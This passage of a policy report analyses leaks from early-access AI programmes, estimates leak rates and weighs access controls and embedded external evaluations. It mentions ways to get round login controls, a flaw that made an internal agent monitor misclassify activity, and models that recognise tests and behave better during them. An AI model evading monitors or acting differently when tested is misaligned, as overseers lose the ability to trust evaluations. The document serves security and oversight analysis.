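| Mythos Preview | Several weeks from partners' first use; same day as the announcement | Two weeks | A source told Bloomberg | Two to three weeks |
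| Oceanus (unconfirmed) | Hours, allegedly | | Online reports | |

Some of these intervals are only upper limits. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* counts a week from the day Meta began taking requests, but the leaker must have waited for approval and so had the files for less than a week. For miqu, the limit is the model's age when it leaked, and the customer may have received it weeks after training ended.

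Three of the six leaks happened within about a week of first access, or four if Mythos is timed from its announcement. This doesn't mean that most early-access models leak within a week, because the table excludes programmes that ended without a leak, and many programmes are too short to produce a late one.

The Sora leak allows a rough check on the invented rate of one leak per 10,000 person-days. Vumetric's *OpenAI’s Sora Generates Photorealistic Videos* (2024) dates OpenAI's announcement, which gave the first artists access, to 15 February 2024. If all of the roughly 300 artists had started that day, they would have accumulated about 85,500 person-days before the leak. At the invented rate, a group of that size would probably have leaked within 23 days.

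So the artists' true leak rate was probably lower, unless most of them joined late. At one leak per 85,500 person-days, a group of 1,000 people would have about an 8 per cent chance of leaking a model within a week. This is still a guess based on a single programme, which is on the list only because it had a leak.

Red teamers had access to Sora from the day it was announced, and OpenAI reports that early testing in 2024 used a version without the final product's safeguards. None of the red teamers is known to have leaked it. They may have been more careful than the artists, or there may have been fewer of them.

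### Programmes with no known leak

Estimating how often early access ends in a leak requires a count of all the programmes, including those that didn't leak, and nobody appears to have made one. There are four confirmed or almost certain leaks (LLaMA, miqu, Sora and Mythos) and one probable one (Stable Diffusion). These five would represent a tenth of programmes if developers ran 50 comparable ones in those years, or one in a hundred if they ran 500. The larger number is plausible because Anthropic calls trials with early customers standard practice.

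In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, while sharing it with a handful of research partners under legal agreements. There is no known leak from those partners. But if, say, 20 people had the full model for six months, the chance of a leak would have been only 30 per cent even at the invented rate, so the lack of a known leak is weak evidence that the agreements worked.

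Meta's OPT-175B is a closer match for LLaMA. In May 2022, Meta offered this language model under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied and were approved, much as it offered LLaMA nine months later. LLaMA was on 4chan within a week, but there was no prominent leak of OPT-175B.

The difference is probably that far more people wanted LLaMA than OPT-175B, not that researchers became much less trustworthy in nine months. The weights of OPT-175B take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and need several data-centre graphics cards, while the smaller LLaMA models soon ran on home computers. ChatGPT had also made language models famous between the two releases. Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA by the time it released Llama 2. It did not publish how many it had approved before the leak, so there is no way to calculate p for LLaMA.

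Meta may also have screened applicants less carefully than it promised because of that demand. Two US senators wrote that its vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal", though they were judging mainly by the leak itself (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

No model is confirmed to have leaked through government testing before release either. Anthropic says the US government was among the outsiders who tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If Oceanus was a test version of Fable 5, the alleged resale would have come from the same round of testing, though nothing suggests that a government tester was involved.

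Government secrecy makes this record hard to interpret. The National Security Agency (NSA) declined to comment when the Associated Press (AP) asked about tests of Mythos on classified systems. The public learned of the tests because Senator Mark Warner mentioned them at a hearing and an official later spoke to AP reporters. Those disclosures were about the test results and gave nobody access to the model. If a tester had lent someone a login, the NSA would have had even less reason to discuss it.

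### Leaks that nobody reports

The LLaMA, miqu and Sora leaks became known at once because the people responsible put the models on public websites. Someone who steals a model for a competitor or a foreign government will try to keep the theft secret. The Mythos group fell in between, since it reportedly tried to avoid Anthropic's notice but gave a journalist a demonstration.

Suppose that ten programmes leak publicly and ten leak secretly, and that outsiders hear about only one of the secret leaks. The record will then contain 11 of the 20 leaks. Ten of those 11 will involve people who wanted an audience, so the typical leaker will look like an enthusiast or a protester, even though half of all the leakers were neither.

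Developers may know of other cases, but they have little reason to publish them, because doing so would embarrass the partner and show other people where to try. Anthropic's September 2026 review of misuse presents only selected cases, so it cannot be used as a count. Public incident databases are similarly limited because they include only reported events and omit programmes in which nothing happened.

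Leaks get more news coverage than uneventful trials, so anyone who judges from memory will probably overestimate how often early access goes wrong. Counting unconfirmed stories such as Oceanus can also make the estimate too high. Leaks that stay secret make it too low, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

### Film screeners and exposed conspiracies

Oscar screeners are one of the few comparable cases where a leak rate can be calculated, because the list of nominated films is fixed and pirates publish what they get. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* reports that in the early 2000s, screeners of every nominated film commonly leaked before the ceremony. The share later fell to roughly half, and to under 10 per cent by 2021. Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* gives a slightly lower peak of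 89 per cent in 2003 and 2004, and 33 per cent for 2015.

These figures show that leaks can be routine when many people hold a copy of something popular. TorrentFreak attributes the decline mainly to streaming and shorter gaps between a film's premiere and its home release, which gave pirates better copies to share and shortened the time in which a screener was worth having. The decline therefore doesn't mean that recipients became more honest. An early copy of a model would likewise be worth having only briefly if the model went on sale a week after testers received it.

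The comparison with films is closest for weights, since both are files that anyone can copy. It is less useful for hosted models, because someone who borrows a login has nothing to publish and may prefer to stay quiet. The figures also count films, not people, so they do not give a value for p.

The nearest published attempt to estimate a rate per person concerns conspiracies. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used almost the same model as the one above to estimate how long a group can keep a secret. For each of three exposed conspiracies, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure. He assumed that the chance of exposure by that time had been at least one half, and calculated the lowest p that would fit.

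| Exposed secret | People | Years | Lowest p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Even the highest of these comes to only about 1 in 1.5 million per person per day. At that rate, 1,000 people would have roughly a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking a model in a week, about a hundredth of the chance calculated from the invented figure.

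Grimes's numbers are a poor guide to leaks of AI models. He deliberately counted too many people, which lowers his estimate of p. For PRISM, for example, he counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* objects that his sample contains only secrets that came out, which raises the estimate. He also had only three cases, and their rates differ by a factor of 60, so they would be weak evidence even without these biases.

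His formula also works better for long periods than for short ones. It allows at most one expected exposure per year, however many people know the secret, so it can never give more than about a 2 per cent chance for a single week. The original version was also wrong for groups that change in size, and Grimes replaced it in *Correction* (2016) with one that adds up the risk over time. The risk for a growing early-access programme has to be added up in the same way, which in the simple model means adding up the person-days.

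Someone who exposes a government scandal may lose a career or go to prison, while a tester who lends a friend a login may hardly think of it as a leak. That difference alone could make p much higher for a hosted model than for a state secret. The rough rate for the Sora artists, one leak in 85,500 person-days, is indeed about 17 times Grimes's highest.

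## Controls on partner access and their cost to outside testing

A developer can reduce the risk of a leak by giving fewer people access for less time, or by making access harder to copy, lend or sell. Most of these controls also hinder honest recipients. They often hinder safety testers most, because testers need to use a model heavily and in unusual ways.

### Keeping the weights from recipients

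If the developer hosts the model, most recipients can leak only their access, which the developer can revoke. Hosting does not stop an intruder who breaks into the developer's systems, as happened at NovelAI. Hosting also rules out some research, although Charnock and colleagues recommend special APIs that would make part of that research possible, an approach known as "structured access".

For customers that will not send their data to a host, a developer can use confidential computing, which lets a customer run a model on its own machines without being able to read the weights. The developer encrypts the weight file before sending it. The customer's processor contains a secret key that the manufacturer built in and the customer cannot read. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result. The developer's server checks the signature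 and the hash, and sends the decryption key only if the machine is running the approved program. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area called a secure enclave. An administrator who copies the file gets only the encrypted version.

The customer still has the machine and plenty of time to look for a flaw in the processor or the approved program. Honest customers can train or compress the model only in ways the approved program allows. For outside testing, Charnock and colleagues warn that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

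### Limiting what a login can do

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways for attackers to get into an organisation, and that leaked keys can work for months. A developer can instead give each person a separate login that produces a token lasting, say, an hour. The person's computer keeps a secret key in a security chip and signs every request with it. A token copied to another computer won't work, because that computer cannot produce the signature.

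Limiting access to an approved computer and requiring hourly logins works against thieves, but a tester who wants to share access can run a small program that takes strangers' requests, sends them from the approved computer and passes back the answers. Hourly logins are also awkward for automated tests that run unattended for days.

The server should also check which models each person may use, so that a valid login doesn't give access to other models even if someone guesses their addresses. Accounts can expire automatically when the work is due to end. Both measures place very little burden on honest testers.

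Developers can also limit access to requests from an organisation's registered network addresses. This works better for a bank than for 300 artists in more than 60 countries, and it doesn't stop outsiders who send their requests through the organisation's own network.

Limiting each account's daily volume makes resale less profitable. The busy resale servers described earlier each sent perhaps 150 million tokens a day. At the alleged Oceanus price, a cap of 10 million tokens a day would limit a reseller's earnings from a tester's account to $160 a day, instead of about $2,400.

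The same limit could make a safety test take too long. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of attempts, the chance that a tester never sees it in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 attempts in which it never happens. At 5,000 tokens each, these would take 15 days under the limit, more than twice as long as outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could raise the limit for a planned test, but a thief who took over the account during the test would get the higher limit too.

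### Alerts, staged rollout and contracts

Alert systems compare an account's activity with its usual pattern or with other accounts. Because leaks are rare, most alerts can be false even when the error rate is low. If 1,000 people had access and leaked at the rough rate estimated for the Sora artists, there would be one leak every 86 days. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of users each day would then raise about 860 false alarms for every real leak. More specific signals, such as one login in use from two countries at once, produce fewer false alarms but also miss more leaks.

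Monitoring can also conflict with testers' need for secrecy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators must keep some test questions private. A developer that records the questions could train its next model on them, which would invalidate the next test. As a compromise, the developer could record the time, origin and size of each request but not its text. These records would be enough to detect mass resale, but not to find out what a small group had done with the model.

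In a staged rollout, the developer starts with a few recipients and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people are exposed to a badly built login system before someone finds the fault. But a first stage without a known leak can be misleading. Partners used Mythos Preview for weeks without one before the announcement attracted outsiders. Staging also delays the benefits. When a model finds software flaws, organisations that have to wait are left with flaws they could have repaired.

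Contracts can forbid sharing, set penalties and require each employee to sign personally. But a tester who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of being caught and paying a $100,000 penalty faces an expected cost of only $5,000, while one busy resale server might bring in $19,000 over eight days. Strict terms can also cause resentment, as OpenAI's approval rule did among the Sora artists.

Before giving a contractor access, a developer can check how the contractor issues logins, screens staff and closes the accounts of people who leave. But the check covers only one point in time, and an employee of a well-run company can still lend a password to friends. Small university groups may struggle to meet requirements written for large firms.

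### Which controls would have stopped the known leaks

The table is based on the assumption that the developer had applied each control from the start. "In place" means that the developer had in fact already applied the control. The table again omits NovelAI.

| Control | LLaMA | miqu | Sora | Mythos Preview | Oceanus (unconfirmed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting the model | Prevented | Prevented | In place | In place | In place |
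| Encrypted hardware | Prevented | Probably prevented | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived logins tied to a device | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps shortened |
| Separate permission for each model | No effect | No effect | No effect | Probably prevented | No effect |
| Network and volume limits | No effect | No effect | Shortened | Unclear | Probably shortened |
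| Alerts on unusual use | No effect | No effect | Perhaps shortened | Perhaps shortened | Probably shortened |
| Staged rollout | Perhaps delayed | No effect | Perhaps prevented | In place | In place |
| Contracts and penalties | In place | Probably in place | Unclear | Probably in place | Probably in place |
| Security checks on vendors | No effect | Perhaps prevented | No effect | Perhaps prevented | Unclear |

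If Meta had hosted LLaMA, the leaker would have had nothing to upload. Encrypted hardware would have had the same result, but few university laboratories owned any, so Meta would have excluded most of the researchers it wanted to help. Login limits and alerts would not have stopped a leaker who had downloaded the files legitimately and could copy them out of Meta's sight. The recipients were researchers rather than vendors, and they had already accepted a licence. Starting with a small group might have delayed the leak, but so many people applied that Meta would have had to turn almost all of them away.

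Hosting would have prevented the miqu leak too, but it would not have suited customers who wanted to keep their data on their own machines. Encrypted hardware suits such customers best, though it was still new for AI models in 2023. Mistral could also have checked how many of a customer's employees could read the file. That might have excluded the leaker, unless they were one of the people who ran the model. A staged rollout would have added little because Mistral had only a few customers. The controls on hosted access do not apply to a file.

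The Sora page produced about 72 videos an hour. If OpenAI had limited each tester to 20 videos a day, more than three times the average, a single token would have lasted about 17 minutes, and the artists would have needed 11 tokens to make all 217 videos. An alert that automatically suspended unusually busy tokens might also have closed the page in less than three hours. Tying tokens to devices would have been a minor obstacle, since the artists could have passed requests through one of their own computers. A check on permissions would not have stopped them, because they were entitled to use Sora. Inspecting vendors or encrypting files would not have helped either, since the leak involved neither. A programme of a few weeks might have ended before the artists organised their protest. Heavy penalties could have deterred some of the protesters, but they would probably have deterred many of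 the volunteers too.

Which controls would have stopped the Mythos Preview leak depends largely on details that Anthropic has not published. A proper permission check would have stopped the group after it guessed the address only if the contractor's worker had no permission to use the model. A login tied to the worker's computer would have stopped friends with a copied password, but not friends whose requests the worker passed on. The group's requests may have come from the contractor's own network and were probably too few to reach a volume limit, but its failed guesses at the address could have set off an alert. A security check might have found the weakness if it was on the contractor's side. The Next Web judged the leak to be as much a failure of the vendor's security as of Anthropic's control over its model.

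If someone sold access to Oceanus, the seller was presumably entitled to use it, so checking permissions would not have helped. Usage limits and alerts would have worked better than in the Mythos case, because resale brings heavier use. A login tied to one device would have made the reseller depend on the tester's computer staying online. Nobody has established whether the alleged seller worked for a vendor.

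### What current rules ask about third parties

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels for model weights, which developers now use as a common scale. Defences at level 1 should stop amateurs, and those at level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 covers organised cybercrime and insiders, level 4 routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. The scale measures how well a developer protects weights, so even a developer at level 5 could suffer a leak like that of Mythos, in which the group needed only a login and an address.

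Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary plans for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, more than two months after the Mythos leak became public. It has three provisions that bear on outsiders:

- To prevent opportunistic theft of weights, it recommends "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates".
- A senior official must review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy.
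- Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports must keep confidential information secret.

The first provision is about software, and the last covers people who read reports, whether or not they have used the models. The review of contracts could cover a programme like Glasswing, but the policy's main text sets no standard for how partners, testers or contractors manage their logins. For models that could help a team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's level 4 and make harm through "unauthorized access" unlikely. That wording is broad enough to include a borrowed login, but Anthropic presents the recommendation as an ambition for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

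OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. It says that access to unreleased weights through interfaces "is rate limited and subject to monitoring", and that OpenAI screens and trains "personnel (employees and contractors)". These are useful controls on people who work for OpenAI, but the framework has no clause on the computers or accounts of partners and independent testers. OpenAI describes its list of security measures as incomplete, and may well cover partners and testers in contracts. OpenAI also expects to learn of some incidents through "notification from regulators or the press", which is probably how Anthropic learned about the Discord group.

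The main developers' promises of outside testing leave them to decide who tests a model, how deeply and for how long. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they will use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as saying it will do so "when available and feasible". OpenAI's clause comes from its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was revising in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

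The European code goes further by requiring signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. It calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues found this too vague and proposed a level of access for each term. Best practice would mean black-box access with minimal information about the model, the state of the art grey-box access with substantial information, and the most innovative level white-box access with comprehensive information. Their reading is unofficial, so a company could claim to comply whether it gives only black-box access or far more.

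An Illinois law, SB 315, instead requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law. Auditors will need sensitive information, so developers will have more outsiders whose access they must protect.

### Fewer recipients or better tests

The security argument for limiting the number of recipients is strongest for testers with deep access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters also learns how to get past those filters, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. An attacker who takes over an evaluator's account could steal the model's weights or plant a backdoor in it.

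Developers can also argue that their own staff are better placed to do much of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, maintains that outside assessments complement but do not replace internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems best. That is true, but it does not address the concern that a company may test its own product too gently.

Evaluators reply that shallow tests make models seem safer than they are. If testers can use only the public version, its safeguards may hide what the model could do once someone bypasses them. Testers who can see the model's internal calculations find weaknesses that questions alone do not reveal. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. More access can also reduce false alarms, since a tester with time to repeat an experiment is less likely to mistake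 a lucky result for a dangerous ability.

This argument has become stronger as models have improved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and behave better during the test. A developer could approve such a model after seeing thousands of harmless answers. Examining the model's internal workings may show whether it has recognised the test, but testers may not understand what they see.

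Academics also want lasting access because other researchers can check a published result only if they can still use the same version of the model. An account that closes after two weeks prevents such checks. A developer that admits only a few evaluators may choose those who are unlikely to embarrass it.

Much of the conflict comes from treating all early users alike. Artists, business customers and chief executives at a retreat do not need access to a model's internals, and a developer could admit fewer of them without weakening any safety test. None of the confirmed leaks is known to have come from an independent safety evaluator, though the Mythos login belonged to a worker at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. To reduce its risk, a developer could therefore cut promotional access first and give a few evaluators more time and deeper access. This would not help academics outside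 the chosen group.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

The main proposal for giving evaluators deep access securely is to have them work in the developer's offices. They use the developer's computers, so they have no credentials to take home, and staff can supervise them. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a remote test would probably have missed it.

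Other industries have detailed rules for such visits. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms and can read a bank's systems but not change them. Visitors to American facilities that hold secret intelligence give up their personal electronic devices. In patent lawsuits, experts inspect a company's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods before an AI evaluator can join a competitor.

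On-site evaluators may still overhear conversations or learn methods that a remote tester would not encounter. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept this, but point out that developers' own employees can often move straight to a rival, so a well-restricted evaluator could pose less risk than an employee. The comparison is fair for trade secrets, but each evaluator adds to the number of people with access.

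Developers took up the idea quickly in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting evaluators, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation to place them inside frontier laboratories. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess models during training as well as before launch, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). The company did not name partners or set terms of access at that point.

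Testing a model during training lets evaluators find problems while the developer can still change how it trains the model. Such testing also exposes more versions of the model for longer, including some without their final safeguards. A leak at that stage would give outsiders a longer head start than a leak a week before launch, so the case for keeping these tests on-site is especially strong.

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups for its embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols that include a secure on-site environment and waiting periods. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is about 720 person-days. At the rough leak rate of the Sora artists, this much access would carry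 less than a 1 per cent chance of a leak. The risk should be lower still because the evaluators will be supervised and use company machines, while the artists worked at home.

Evaluators may have to give up some independence in exchange for access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to OpenAI by the non-profit Transluce, starting in early December. OpenAI provides the devices, approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

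Vetting staff and supplying devices directly reduce the risk of a leak. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to justify as a protection against leaks, since a finding that a model deceives its users need not help anyone obtain or copy it. OpenAI may have other aims, such as protecting its plans or avoiding public alarm. Transluce itself says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise, and many safety researchers told NPR much the same.

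Evaluators may also have financial ties to the developer whose models they test. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic chose evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm it is paying at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic wrote that funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. Accenture can presumably meet strict security requirements more easily than a university group, but it has more to lose by displeasing Anthropic.

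A secure remote room would suit evaluators who cannot move into a developer's offices for months. The evaluator connects to a computer inside the developer's network and sees only its screen. The model, test programs and results stay on that computer, and the developer inspects anything the evaluator wants to take out. Researchers already use similar systems to study confidential health records. A remote room prevents bulk copying of files, but the evaluator can still photograph the screen or let somebody else sit at the keyboard. The developer also has to keep updating the room's software to match its real internal systems, which change constantly.

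Neither arrangement would work for most of Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations. They need Mythos to search their own software for flaws, often with many employees using it at once. A bank or power company also has good reasons not to move its code into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can give these organisations fewer logins and stricter limits, but it cannot supervise them as closely as it could supervise six visiting evaluators.
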